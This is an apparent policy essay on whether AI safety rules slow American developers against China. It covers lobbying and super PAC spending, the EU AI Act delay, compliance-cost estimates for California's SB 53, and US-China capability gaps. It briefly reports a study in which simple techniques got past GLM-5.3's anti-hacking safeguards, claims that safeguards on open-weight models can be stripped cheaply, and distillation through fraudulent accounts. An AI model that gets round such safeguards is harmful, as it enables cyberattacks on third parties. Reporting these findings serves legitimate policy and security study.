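Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. Super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, must disclose their donors and election spending. Issue One, Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) add up the filings. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* relays the Financial Times' figures for early 2026, and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) gives a tracker's total for the election.

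| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by eight large technology companies, on all subjects | 2025 | $71 million | Issue One |
| Lobbying firms' income from AI-related work | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $5.75 million | Digi.no |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | Third quarter of 2026 | About $7.5 million | POGO |
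| Gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and allied groups | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| AI super PAC spending on House and Senate races | 2026 elections | $79 million | Stan |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. They also don't show how much money was spent opposing safeguards. Anthropic, for example, generally favors more regulation than its rivals, and it spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million.

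The super PACs are also divided over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

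Leading the Future has used the competitiveness argument since its launch statement, in which it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026, its leaders were still presenting light regulation as crucial to the race with China, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In Texas, one of its affiliates ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, that never explicitly mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found only a reference to his support for technology investment in the state to "defeat China", a goal voters could share while still wanting AI companies to test their models.

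The other network's backers also want America ahead of China. When Anthropic announced its gift to Public First's nonprofit in February 2026, it named export controls on AI chips as one of the policies it wanted the group to support. The two networks' backers disagree about whether safeguards put America's lead at risk.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so it's hard to say that either network persuaded voters.

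### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, its largest outlay on a competitive race in the general election, but she lost. Public First helped defeat Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, whose office had warned the Commerce Department about ceding AI dominance to the Chinese Communist Party. The winner, Manny Rutinel, was a main author of Colorado's original AI law.

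Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First also had failures, including the nearly $1 million it spent on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost in November. A national swing of that size would have defeated many of these candidates whatever they thought about AI, so the results do not show what voters thought of the competitiveness argument.

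The Democrats' win in Congress upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Democrats win Congress*. Frank Pallone, who wants to "rein in Big Tech", is in line to lead the House committee that handles much of AI policy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a tougher bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. That forecast may be too confident, because President Trump can veto any bill and Democrats will need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

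*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. This fall is poor evidence for the cost premise, because on election night voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data-center capacity, and a shortage of computing power would slow developers far more directly than an audit would. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which can fall without China gaining anything.

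### Europe's delay

Cruz's committee presented European regulation as an example to avoid. European companies have made much the same complaint to their own governments, describing the United States as well as China as rivals.

Their best-known ally is Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who published a report on European competitiveness in September 2024. Draghi attributed most of the gap between American and European output, which had widened since 2002, to slower productivity growth in Europe. Outside the technology sector, European productivity had roughly kept pace with America's over 20 years, so Europe's problem was its failure to grow large technology companies. Draghi blamed that failure on fragmented markets, scarce risk capital and heavy regulation. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

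According to Krugman's figures, European workers have kept up with Americans in the value of what they produce per hour, which casts doubt on the gap Draghi describes. Even if Draghi is right about the gap, the EU's AI Act can't have caused it, because the Act came into force only a month before his report. Older rules, such as those on data protection, could have contributed. Deregulation would also address only part of the problem he diagnoses, since a start-up that can't raise money in Europe will still be short of money after the EU repeals a reporting duty.

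The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Those duties were to start on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules endangered Europe's ability to compete. The Commission refused within days. In September Draghi also called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

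On November 19 the Commission partly gave way by proposing a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on the final dates in May 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months.

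The companies had a stronger argument than competitiveness, which was that the technical standards explaining how to comply with the high-risk rules were late. Companies could have faced fines before they had detailed instructions, which is a good reason for delay even if Europe has no rivals. Still, the Commission presented the omnibus as a way to help European competitiveness, and Draghi's report had made simplification a priority in Brussels, so the competitiveness argument probably made officials more willing to accept the one about late standards.

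The delay is poorly suited to a race to build the best models. It left in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had begun in August 2025, although the July letter had asked for a pause on those as well. The relief went to companies that make or use software for purposes such as hiring and lending. Foreign companies also benefited, because the Act covers anyone who sells such systems in Europe, so American and Chinese suppliers got the same extra 16 months as European ones.

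## Whether safeguards slow developers

The European companies that asked for a pause in the AI Act complained partly that nobody had yet explained how to comply. That is a different problem from a large bill, and the cost premise covers both. A safeguard can slow a developer through four channels:

- Money, such as fees for auditors, lawyers and outside testers.
- Staff time, when engineers write reports instead of working on the next model.
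- Delay, when a company has a finished product but may not release it yet.
- Uncertainty about what the law requires, which can lead a company to overspend on caution or drop a product.

A duty to disclose, like the one in California's AB 2013, mostly takes up staff time. Independent audits, which Illinois legislators voted to require, also cost money. Requiring a product to pass a test before it can be sold causes delay. A duty to take reasonable care, like the one in Colorado's original law, creates uncertainty because a company may not learn whether its care was reasonable until the state sues.

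The money and staff time that safeguards require burden small companies most. Delay is a bigger worry for frontier developers, because a competitor may surpass their best model within months. Vague laws can hurt either kind of company, since a start-up may not be able to afford a lawyer to interpret them, and a frontier developer has more to lose if its lawyers get them wrong.

### What SB 53 requires

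California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a good test of the cost premise because it targets the companies that are supposed to be racing China. It covers developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. The heaviest duties fall on those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts about five to eight such companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

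- publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and review it every year;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

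Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to report incidents too, but their model reports need only basic facts such as intended uses.

SB 53 has no waiting period, so a developer can publish the required report on the day it releases the model. A system card, the safety document that many companies already publish, counts as the report if it contains the required information. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. For them, the extra work is mainly the summaries for the state, the incident reports and a more careful legal check of what they publish. The meaning of words such as "material" is still somewhat uncertain, but developers write their own frameworks, and the law excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

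The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It was $10 million before late amendments, according to a California Assembly analysis. The same amendments let companies keep their assessments of internal use out of public view.

### Estimates of what it costs

There seems to be no official estimate of SB 53's cost to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Justice Department expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. That figure is the government's cost under a July 2025 draft that also required audits from 2030.

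The closest independent estimate is for New York's RAISE Act, a bill similar to SB 53. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These figures are guesses generated by the models, not measurements of actual compliance work. They are also based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which was more demanding than SB 53 because it required outside audits and five years of record-keeping.

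The Commerce Department expected a reporting rule it proposed under President Biden to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, converts this to 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group said the department's estimate was far too low. The chief executive of a crypto-payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

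Trade groups have an interest in high estimates, but official estimates are not very reliable either. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The calculation below therefore uses the highest figure for New York's bill.

### From dollars to days

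Expressing the compliance cost as days of spending makes it comparable across companies of different sizes. The number of days is 365 × *C* / *S*, where *C* is the yearly compliance cost and *S* is the company's total yearly spending.

| | Frontier developer | Twenty-person company |
|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53, with the hours for New York's heavier bill | California's proposed rules on risk assessments and automated decisions |
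| First-year hours | 2,810 | 480 |
| Cost per hour | $400 (assumed) | $56.40 for 120 hours; $91.14 for 360 hours |
| First-year cost | $1.12 million | $39,578 |
| Yearly spending | $500 million (assumed) | $4 million (assumed) |
| Cost as a share of spending | 0.22% | 0.99% |
| Days of spending | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The $400 is close to the highest hourly rate Rinehart quotes, for contract software engineers. The $500 million is based on a company that is right at SB 53's revenue threshold and spends all its revenue. That figure is probably too low for a frontier developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training program in 2026, and $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. If a developer spends $10 billion a year (also an assumption), SB 53 costs it about as much as it spends in an hour.

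The hours and wages for the small company come from economists who assessed the rules for California. The $4 million is based on an assumed $200,000 per employee, including overheads. California's privacy law doesn't cover every company of this size, but it would cover one that bought or sold personal data about 100,000 Californians.

The small company's cost is more than four times the frontier developer's as a share of spending. If the small company has no suitable staff and hires contractors at the market rates Rinehart found, its first-year cost rises to about $160,000, or 15 days of its spending. The state's economists expected the yearly cost to fall after that to between 15 and 30 percent of the first year's.

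Even if SB 53 cost the frontier developer ten times more than estimated, the total would equal eight days of its spending. A far more ambitious proposal might cost each developer about that much. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a ballot measure to create a California commission for frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover. If five companies split $50 million (both numbers are assumed), each would pay $10 million. The office called the effect on companies' investment decisions "uncertain".

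A rule that costs a company one day of spending could still delay its work by more than a day. The 2,810 hours amount to about 1.4 full-time jobs, which is trivial for a company with 1,000 engineers. But if only ten people understand the model's dangerous capabilities well enough to write the reports, they would lose 14 percent of their working time, and the company couldn't quickly hire replacements. The Cato Institute argues more generally that the cost of regulation includes the projects a company never starts. This is the best form of the cost premise, because it explains how a rule that costs little to follow could still slow development substantially. A company that relies on it should be able to say which scarce employees the rule ties up and what they would otherwise be building.

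A different law that made both companies hold a finished product for 30 days could cost them much more than the paperwork does. Assuming the new model would raise the frontier developer's revenue of $500 million by 20 percent, the wait would cost it $8.2 million, about seven times the cost of the paperwork. If the small company has nothing else to sell, it would spend about $329,000 while it waits, or eight times its compliance bill.

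But the delay from a fixed wait does not usually add up from one model to the next. If researchers start on the next model during a 30-day wait, each model comes out a month late, and the developer's public lead shrinks by one month in total, however many models it releases. The delay could grow if the next model depended on income or user data from the last one, or if the law also stopped the company from using the model internally for research.

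### Evidence that regulation reduces innovation

Some of the best evidence that rules can discourage invention comes from French labor law. Once a company has 50 employees, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used this jump in obligations to test whether companies avoided growing.

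The share of companies that innovated, measured by patents, dipped among those with just under 50 employees. Companies near the threshold might differ for other reasons, so the economists also studied how companies responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Higher demand normally leads to more patents, but companies just below the threshold responded much less. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules work like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. Annual growth would fall from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent.

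SB 53 also has a threshold, and its burden could be similar at first. A developer with $500 million in revenue and an assumed 10 percent profit margin makes $50 million, so a first-year cost of $1.12 million is 2.2 percent of its profit. A company just under the threshold might have some reason to stay there. But most of SB 53's cost is fixed, so it shrinks as a share of profit as the company grows, whereas a French works council's minimum budget rises with payroll. The leading developers are also far past the threshold. Aghion and colleagues found the loss only in incremental patents, not radical ones. They think a French company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants a breakthrough big enough to carry it well past 50 employees.

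The effects of the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), look much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect in May 2018, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. Most of the apps that left probably had few users. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that later reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as sharply as the total. The economists estimated that users' benefit from apps would eventually fall by about a third.

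They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers make it more believable that the law caused at least some of the decline. The timing alone can't prove that, because the GDPR covered anyone anywhere who handled Europeans' data, and the economists had trouble finding apps that the law didn't affect. Anything else that changed in Google's store around May 2018 could have contributed.

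The app study is a serious warning about broad AI laws, which, like the GDPR, reach thousands of small companies with uncertain products. It is much less relevant to SB 53, which does not restrict the sale of access to models. The GDPR raised developers' costs and also reduced their income by limiting how they could use personal data to sell advertising.

The GDPR may also have discouraged American investors from backing EU ventures. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (NBER, 2025) reports that they made about 80 deals a month in EU ventures in 2014 and about 50 after the law took effect, while their deals in American ventures rose from 200 to about 350. This shift is closer to a loss of national competitiveness than a fall in the number of apps is, although American start-ups may have become more attractive for reasons unrelated to the GDPR.

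### Evidence of small or positive effects

Abiri argues that good regulation often speeds up innovation, relying heavily on research into environmental rules. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed that research in 2017 in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*. They found that these rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, particularly in heavily polluting or energy-intensive industries, but that the effects are small compared with general trends in production. The rules also led companies to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits did not appear large enough to cover the regulated companies' costs.

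This supports Abiri's view that warnings of ruin are usually exaggerated, but not the stronger claim that regulation pays for itself. That claim is a form of Porter's hypothesis. The business scholar Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push companies to find improvements they had overlooked, and that the savings can exceed the cost of complying. The hypothesis has a weak version, which is only that regulation leads to more innovation of the kind it targets, and a strong version, which is that regulation makes companies more productive overall.

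The weak version of the Porter hypothesis has better support. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined 58 papers in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), an analysis of 103 publications, reports little consensus in earlier research on whether that innovation makes companies more profitable. The OECD calls the evidence on the hypothesis as a whole inconclusive, with results that differ between countries, industries and companies.

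For AI, the equivalent of green innovation would be better ways to test models, secure them and find out why they misbehave. Safeguards would probably produce more of these, and some might also make models more useful, since customers want software that does what they ask. But a power station lasts for decades, and its owner can usually absorb a year's delay, so an effect too small to matter in the electricity industry could still matter in AI.

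Few studies have examined AI rules themselves, and their findings conflict. A comparison of more than 55,000 AI start-ups found that the number of new ones in the EU fell relative to the United States after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. But a study of AI in healthcare found no lasting change in device approvals or patent filings after the proposal. Both studies measured reactions to a proposal rather than the cost of obeying a law. The start-up data also ran to 2023, so they included the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. That boom was centered in the United States and would have widened the gap even without the proposal.

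### Where the industry's figures come from

With so little direct evidence, people on both sides use forecasts. The most popular is that complying with the EU's AI Act adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces this to a 2021 paper by Moritz Laurer and colleagues at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped estimate the Act's costs for the European Commission. The 17 percent is a compliance cost of about €29,000 divided by an assumed development cost of €170,000 for one system.

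Laurer's group wrote the paper because they thought others were misusing the 17 percent figure. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, had predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Laurer's group objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, and only when the developer wasn't already doing any of the required work. Assuming a tenth of AI systems are high-risk, the average extra cost across all systems would be at most 1.7 percent.

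*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats the 17 percent along with another common figure, a cost of up to €400,000. Most of that cost is for a quality-management system, meaning a company's procedures for checking its own products. A company sets up the system once, not for every model, and makers of products such as medical devices normally have one already.

Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026), in *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, write that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems, and attribute this to "industry estimates". Both work for Dentons, a law firm that advises companies on regulatory risk. Their figure is probably the European one, which is an upper estimate for high-risk systems under a different law and does not measure the cost of differing state laws.

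The article's most striking example is PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, paid more than $344,000 per deployment and later closed. Those costs must have been a severe burden, but the figures appear to come from a 2023 paper that PerceptIn's founder co-wrote. If so, the company incurred them before states passed the AI laws that the article blames. Compliance is also unusually demanding for a company putting experimental vehicles on public roads.

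Richardson and Tanenblatt also cite a "compliance trap", in which tripling a start-up's fixed compliance costs turns a 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. If nothing else changes, the added cost is twice the original and equals 20 percent of revenue, so the start-up was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. Tripling that would put a company in trouble, but the twenty-person company above spends about 1 percent.

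Crenshaw and Richards (2025) estimate for the US Chamber of Commerce that copying Colorado's original law across the country could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. The Chamber got these numbers by putting a projected 1 percent fall in productivity into an economic model. That projection came from the Common Sense Institute, which had studied the law in Colorado, and it largely determines the estimates. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect, so nobody could check the projection against actual results.

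The two forecasts are also hard to reconcile, and one of them is probably far off. The institute expected the law to cost Colorado $7 billion. The state produces a little under 2 percent of national output, so a proportionate national loss would be more than $350 billion, over six times the Chamber's figure.

Crenshaw and Richards add that California's new privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules will cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, and suggest that the 29.2 million small businesses in other states would face significant costs just to operate in every market. However, the state's economists counted only 52,326 businesses of any size under its privacy law, so the rules are unlikely to affect the local coffee shop that Crenshaw and Richards worry about. Automated-decision rules made up about a quarter of the first-year cost the economists estimated, and cybersecurity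 rules made up more than half.

Their survey of small businesses is harder to dismiss. A third of owners said they would use AI less if they faced rules like Colorado's and California's, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but if even some of these owners cut back, the country would lose productivity without any developer slowing down.

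All these estimates also assume roughly today's methods of compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that manual checks will not keep up with AI however much companies spend, so software will have to do much of the checking. If it can, compliance should take fewer hours, and small companies would gain most.

### How much a patchwork adds

A second state law adds much to a company's costs only if it requires different work, and the two best-known laws now require much the same work from frontier developers. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to adopt California's revenue threshold and reduce penalties, which could make it easier to comply in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical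 apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. Assuming nine-tenths of the work for New York repeats the work for California, New York's law would add about two hours of spending to the 0.8 days in the example above.

SB 53 also lets a developer follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's, if California decides that the federal rule is at least as strict.

The complaint is stronger for companies that make or use AI for decisions about people. Richardson and Tanenblatt describe a hiring tool that had to follow California's rules on bias testing and four years of record-keeping, and undergo an impact assessment in Colorado and an independent audit in New York City. Colorado has since dropped its assessment requirement, but California and New York City still require different work. Broad laws can also be expensive for users. StateScoop reported that a California Senate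 committee estimated that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, could cost state and local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

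## Whether rivals are freer and whether a lead lasts

China's rules on generative AI took effect more than two years before California's SB 53. American policymakers still often hear that China has little intention of regulating AI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, fairly complained about this in The Wire China. Chinese companies could still be less constrained than American ones, depending on what China's rules require and how strictly officials enforce them.

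### What China requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship, has built up its AI rules in stages:

- Since March 2022, services whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion have had to file details of those algorithms within ten working days of launch.
- Since August 2023, a generative AI service of that kind has had to pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the public in mainland China.
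- Since September 2025, providers have had to embed a hidden label in AI-generated content and usually add a visible one.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for support for AI research and closer monitoring of AI risks, but it places few specific duties on developers. The government began work on a general AI law in mid-2023, but its 2025 legislative plan no longer listed a draft.

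Registration takes the most work. Under the standard officials use, a developer needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer. Many of the risks concern political content, such as inciting people to subvert state power. Others include discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The standard mentions self-copying AI and biological weapons only as long-term dangers to watch.

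China is stricter than American states or the EU about launches and content, and looser about catastrophic risk:

| Duty | China | US states | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Assessment and registration of public services that could sway opinion | None for frontier models; SB 53 requires a report at release | None for general-purpose models; assessment of high-risk systems from December 2027 |
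| Limits on content | Broad, including political speech | Few, mainly on deepfakes and sexual images | Few; other EU laws cover illegal content |
| Labels | Hidden, and usually visible too | California: hidden, with a visible option, for large providers | Machine-readable marks; visible notice on deepfakes |
| Training data | Lawful sources; sampling for banned content | California: public summary | Public summary and a copyright policy |
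| Catastrophic risk | Voluntary framework | California and New York: published plans for managing it | Assessment and reduction of risks from the largest models |
| Incident reports | Cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour | SB 53: 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Serious incidents with the largest models, without undue delay |
| Automated decisions about people | Explanation on request; right to refuse a major decision made only by software | Colorado, from January 2027: notice and explanation | High-risk rules from December 2027 |

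### Who bears the heavier burden

A Chinese company must get government approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, a step that no American state requires. One developer told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months. The rules also help Chinese developers by helping to keep American chatbots out of the Chinese market.

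But Beijing has eased the rules where they might hold the industry back. An April 2023 draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version, which the state planning commission and other economic ministries co-signed, requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempts research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the public. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that enforcement is lenient as well, since the Chinese state invests in AI companies and buys from them while regulating them.

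GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu, shows how a developer can face strict content rules and still release something dangerous. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards against hacking between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its comparison deserves some caution. Zhipu had delayed releasing the model's weights, apparently by its own choice, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed no Chinese lab had publicly done this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

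Whether China's rules offset America's depends on whether the lead is in domestic sales or in model capability. In selling to the public at home, a Chinese developer loses months on its first registration, while SB 53 costs an American frontier developer about a day's worth of spending, so the difference favors the American. In model capability, neither country's rules hold up research, so American developers still lose at most about a day relative to Chinese ones. If a law made American developers wait 30 days before using a new model even internally, their lead could shrink by the full 30 days, because China has no matching rule.

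The AI Act also binds Chinese developers that sell in Europe, but California's SB 53 applies less evenly in practice because of its size thresholds. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Later Chinese models are bigger, but some may still fall outside the law while their American rivals are covered. The law also leaves out small American developers.

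### How far behind China is

Much of the debate still relies on figures from 2025. Abiri, for example, argues that leads do not last, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent over the thirteen months to early 2025. None of the models compared is anywhere near the frontier now.

Newer estimates express the gap either as a difference in test scores or as a number of months. To get months, researchers find the date when the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has today. This requires a way to compare models that took different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method inspired by the statistics of school exams. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, a model 200 points higher has three times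 the odds of solving a given task. If an American model solves a task 80 percent of the time (odds of 4 to 1), a model 200 points lower solves it about 57 percent of the time (odds of 4 to 3). Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many tests into one scale.

Percentage gaps between scores are easier to calculate, but they shrink near the top of a test. If the leader scores 97 out of 100 and its rival scores 94, the gap is about 3 percent, yet the rival fails twice as often.

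The estimated percentage gap between American and Chinese AI has shrunk fast. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, which the Chinese state owns. Estimates in months suggest a less dramatic change. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American labs six to nine months ahead, and a Mozilla report puts Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

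The measured gap in hacking ability, for example, depends heavily on the model and the test. In July, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported a very large gap, but CAISI cautioned that Kimi's score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. After GLM-5.3 arrived, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a much smaller gap.

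| Source | Date in 2026 | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June | Overall scores of Chinese and American models | 6% |
| Shen | July | Kimi K3 and top US models, cyberattack ability | 32.2% against an average of 76.2% |
| Barry | After GLM-5.3's release | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber ability | 6–7 months |
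| China Daily | October | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |
| Freedom Frequency | November | Leading labs | 6–9 months |

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned against still assuming that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their evidence was that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Five months is close to six, and Barry's broader index still puts the gap at six or seven. Developers may also have a strong model for some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement can understate the lead.

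Even a lead of a few months can be useful to a country. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, and they found more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software before attackers had anything similar, according to Fasano and colleagues. But the defenders benefited because Anthropic held back its product, which is the kind of caution that opponents of safeguards say is too risky for the country.

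### How capability spreads

The premise that a lead lasts can mean that a country keeps one ability to itself for a long time, or that it stays some months ahead while both sides improve. American labs have managed only the second. Abiri is right that their individual advances don't stay exclusive, but this doesn't show that the country's position is fragile.

Advances spread in several ways, including through published model weights, which anyone can copy. The House committees say that users can remove the safeguards from these models with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A good deal of Chinese capability now reaches America this way. The committees examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to customize.

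American and Chinese labs can also use each other's published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and DeepSeek explained in January 2025 how it had trained a model to reason. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. This gives the United States an advantage because, according to Wang, high pay and plentiful computing power attract many Chinese researchers to American labs.

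The most disputed channel is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, partly through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

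If that conclusion is right, it weakens the case against modest safeguards. Suppose a share *s* of Chinese progress depends on copying American models. An American delay of *d* months then also delays China by roughly *s* × *d*, even if Beijing imposes no rules, and the lead shrinks by only (1 − *s*) × *d*. If half of China's progress came from copying, a two-month American delay would shorten the lead by one month. Nobody knows the true share, but a politician who says that China mostly steals its AI can't consistently claim that China would carry on at full speed while America paused.

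### Why a lead might grow

AI is increasingly useful for AI research, so the leader might pull away. Suppose American labs are eight months ahead and are the first to build a model that doubles the speed of research. Over the next eight months they make 16 months' worth of ordinary progress while Chinese labs make eight. The Chinese labs then build a similar model and speed up too. They are still eight months behind by the calendar, but the gap in ability is now worth 16 months of ordinary progress. Each further acceleration would widen that gap.

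This is the best reply to Abiri on whether a lead lasts, because a lag that looks constant in months could become decisive. Its weak point is assuming that the accelerating model doesn't spread. If the leader released it, or sold access that rivals could exploit, China would speed up sooner.

The calendar lag would grow if China lacked the chips to run as many AI researchers as America. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that America starts from great strength and mainly has to avoid helping China catch up. That is a reason to keep American computing power from China, but not to drop a reporting duty in California.

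### Chips, energy, money and talent

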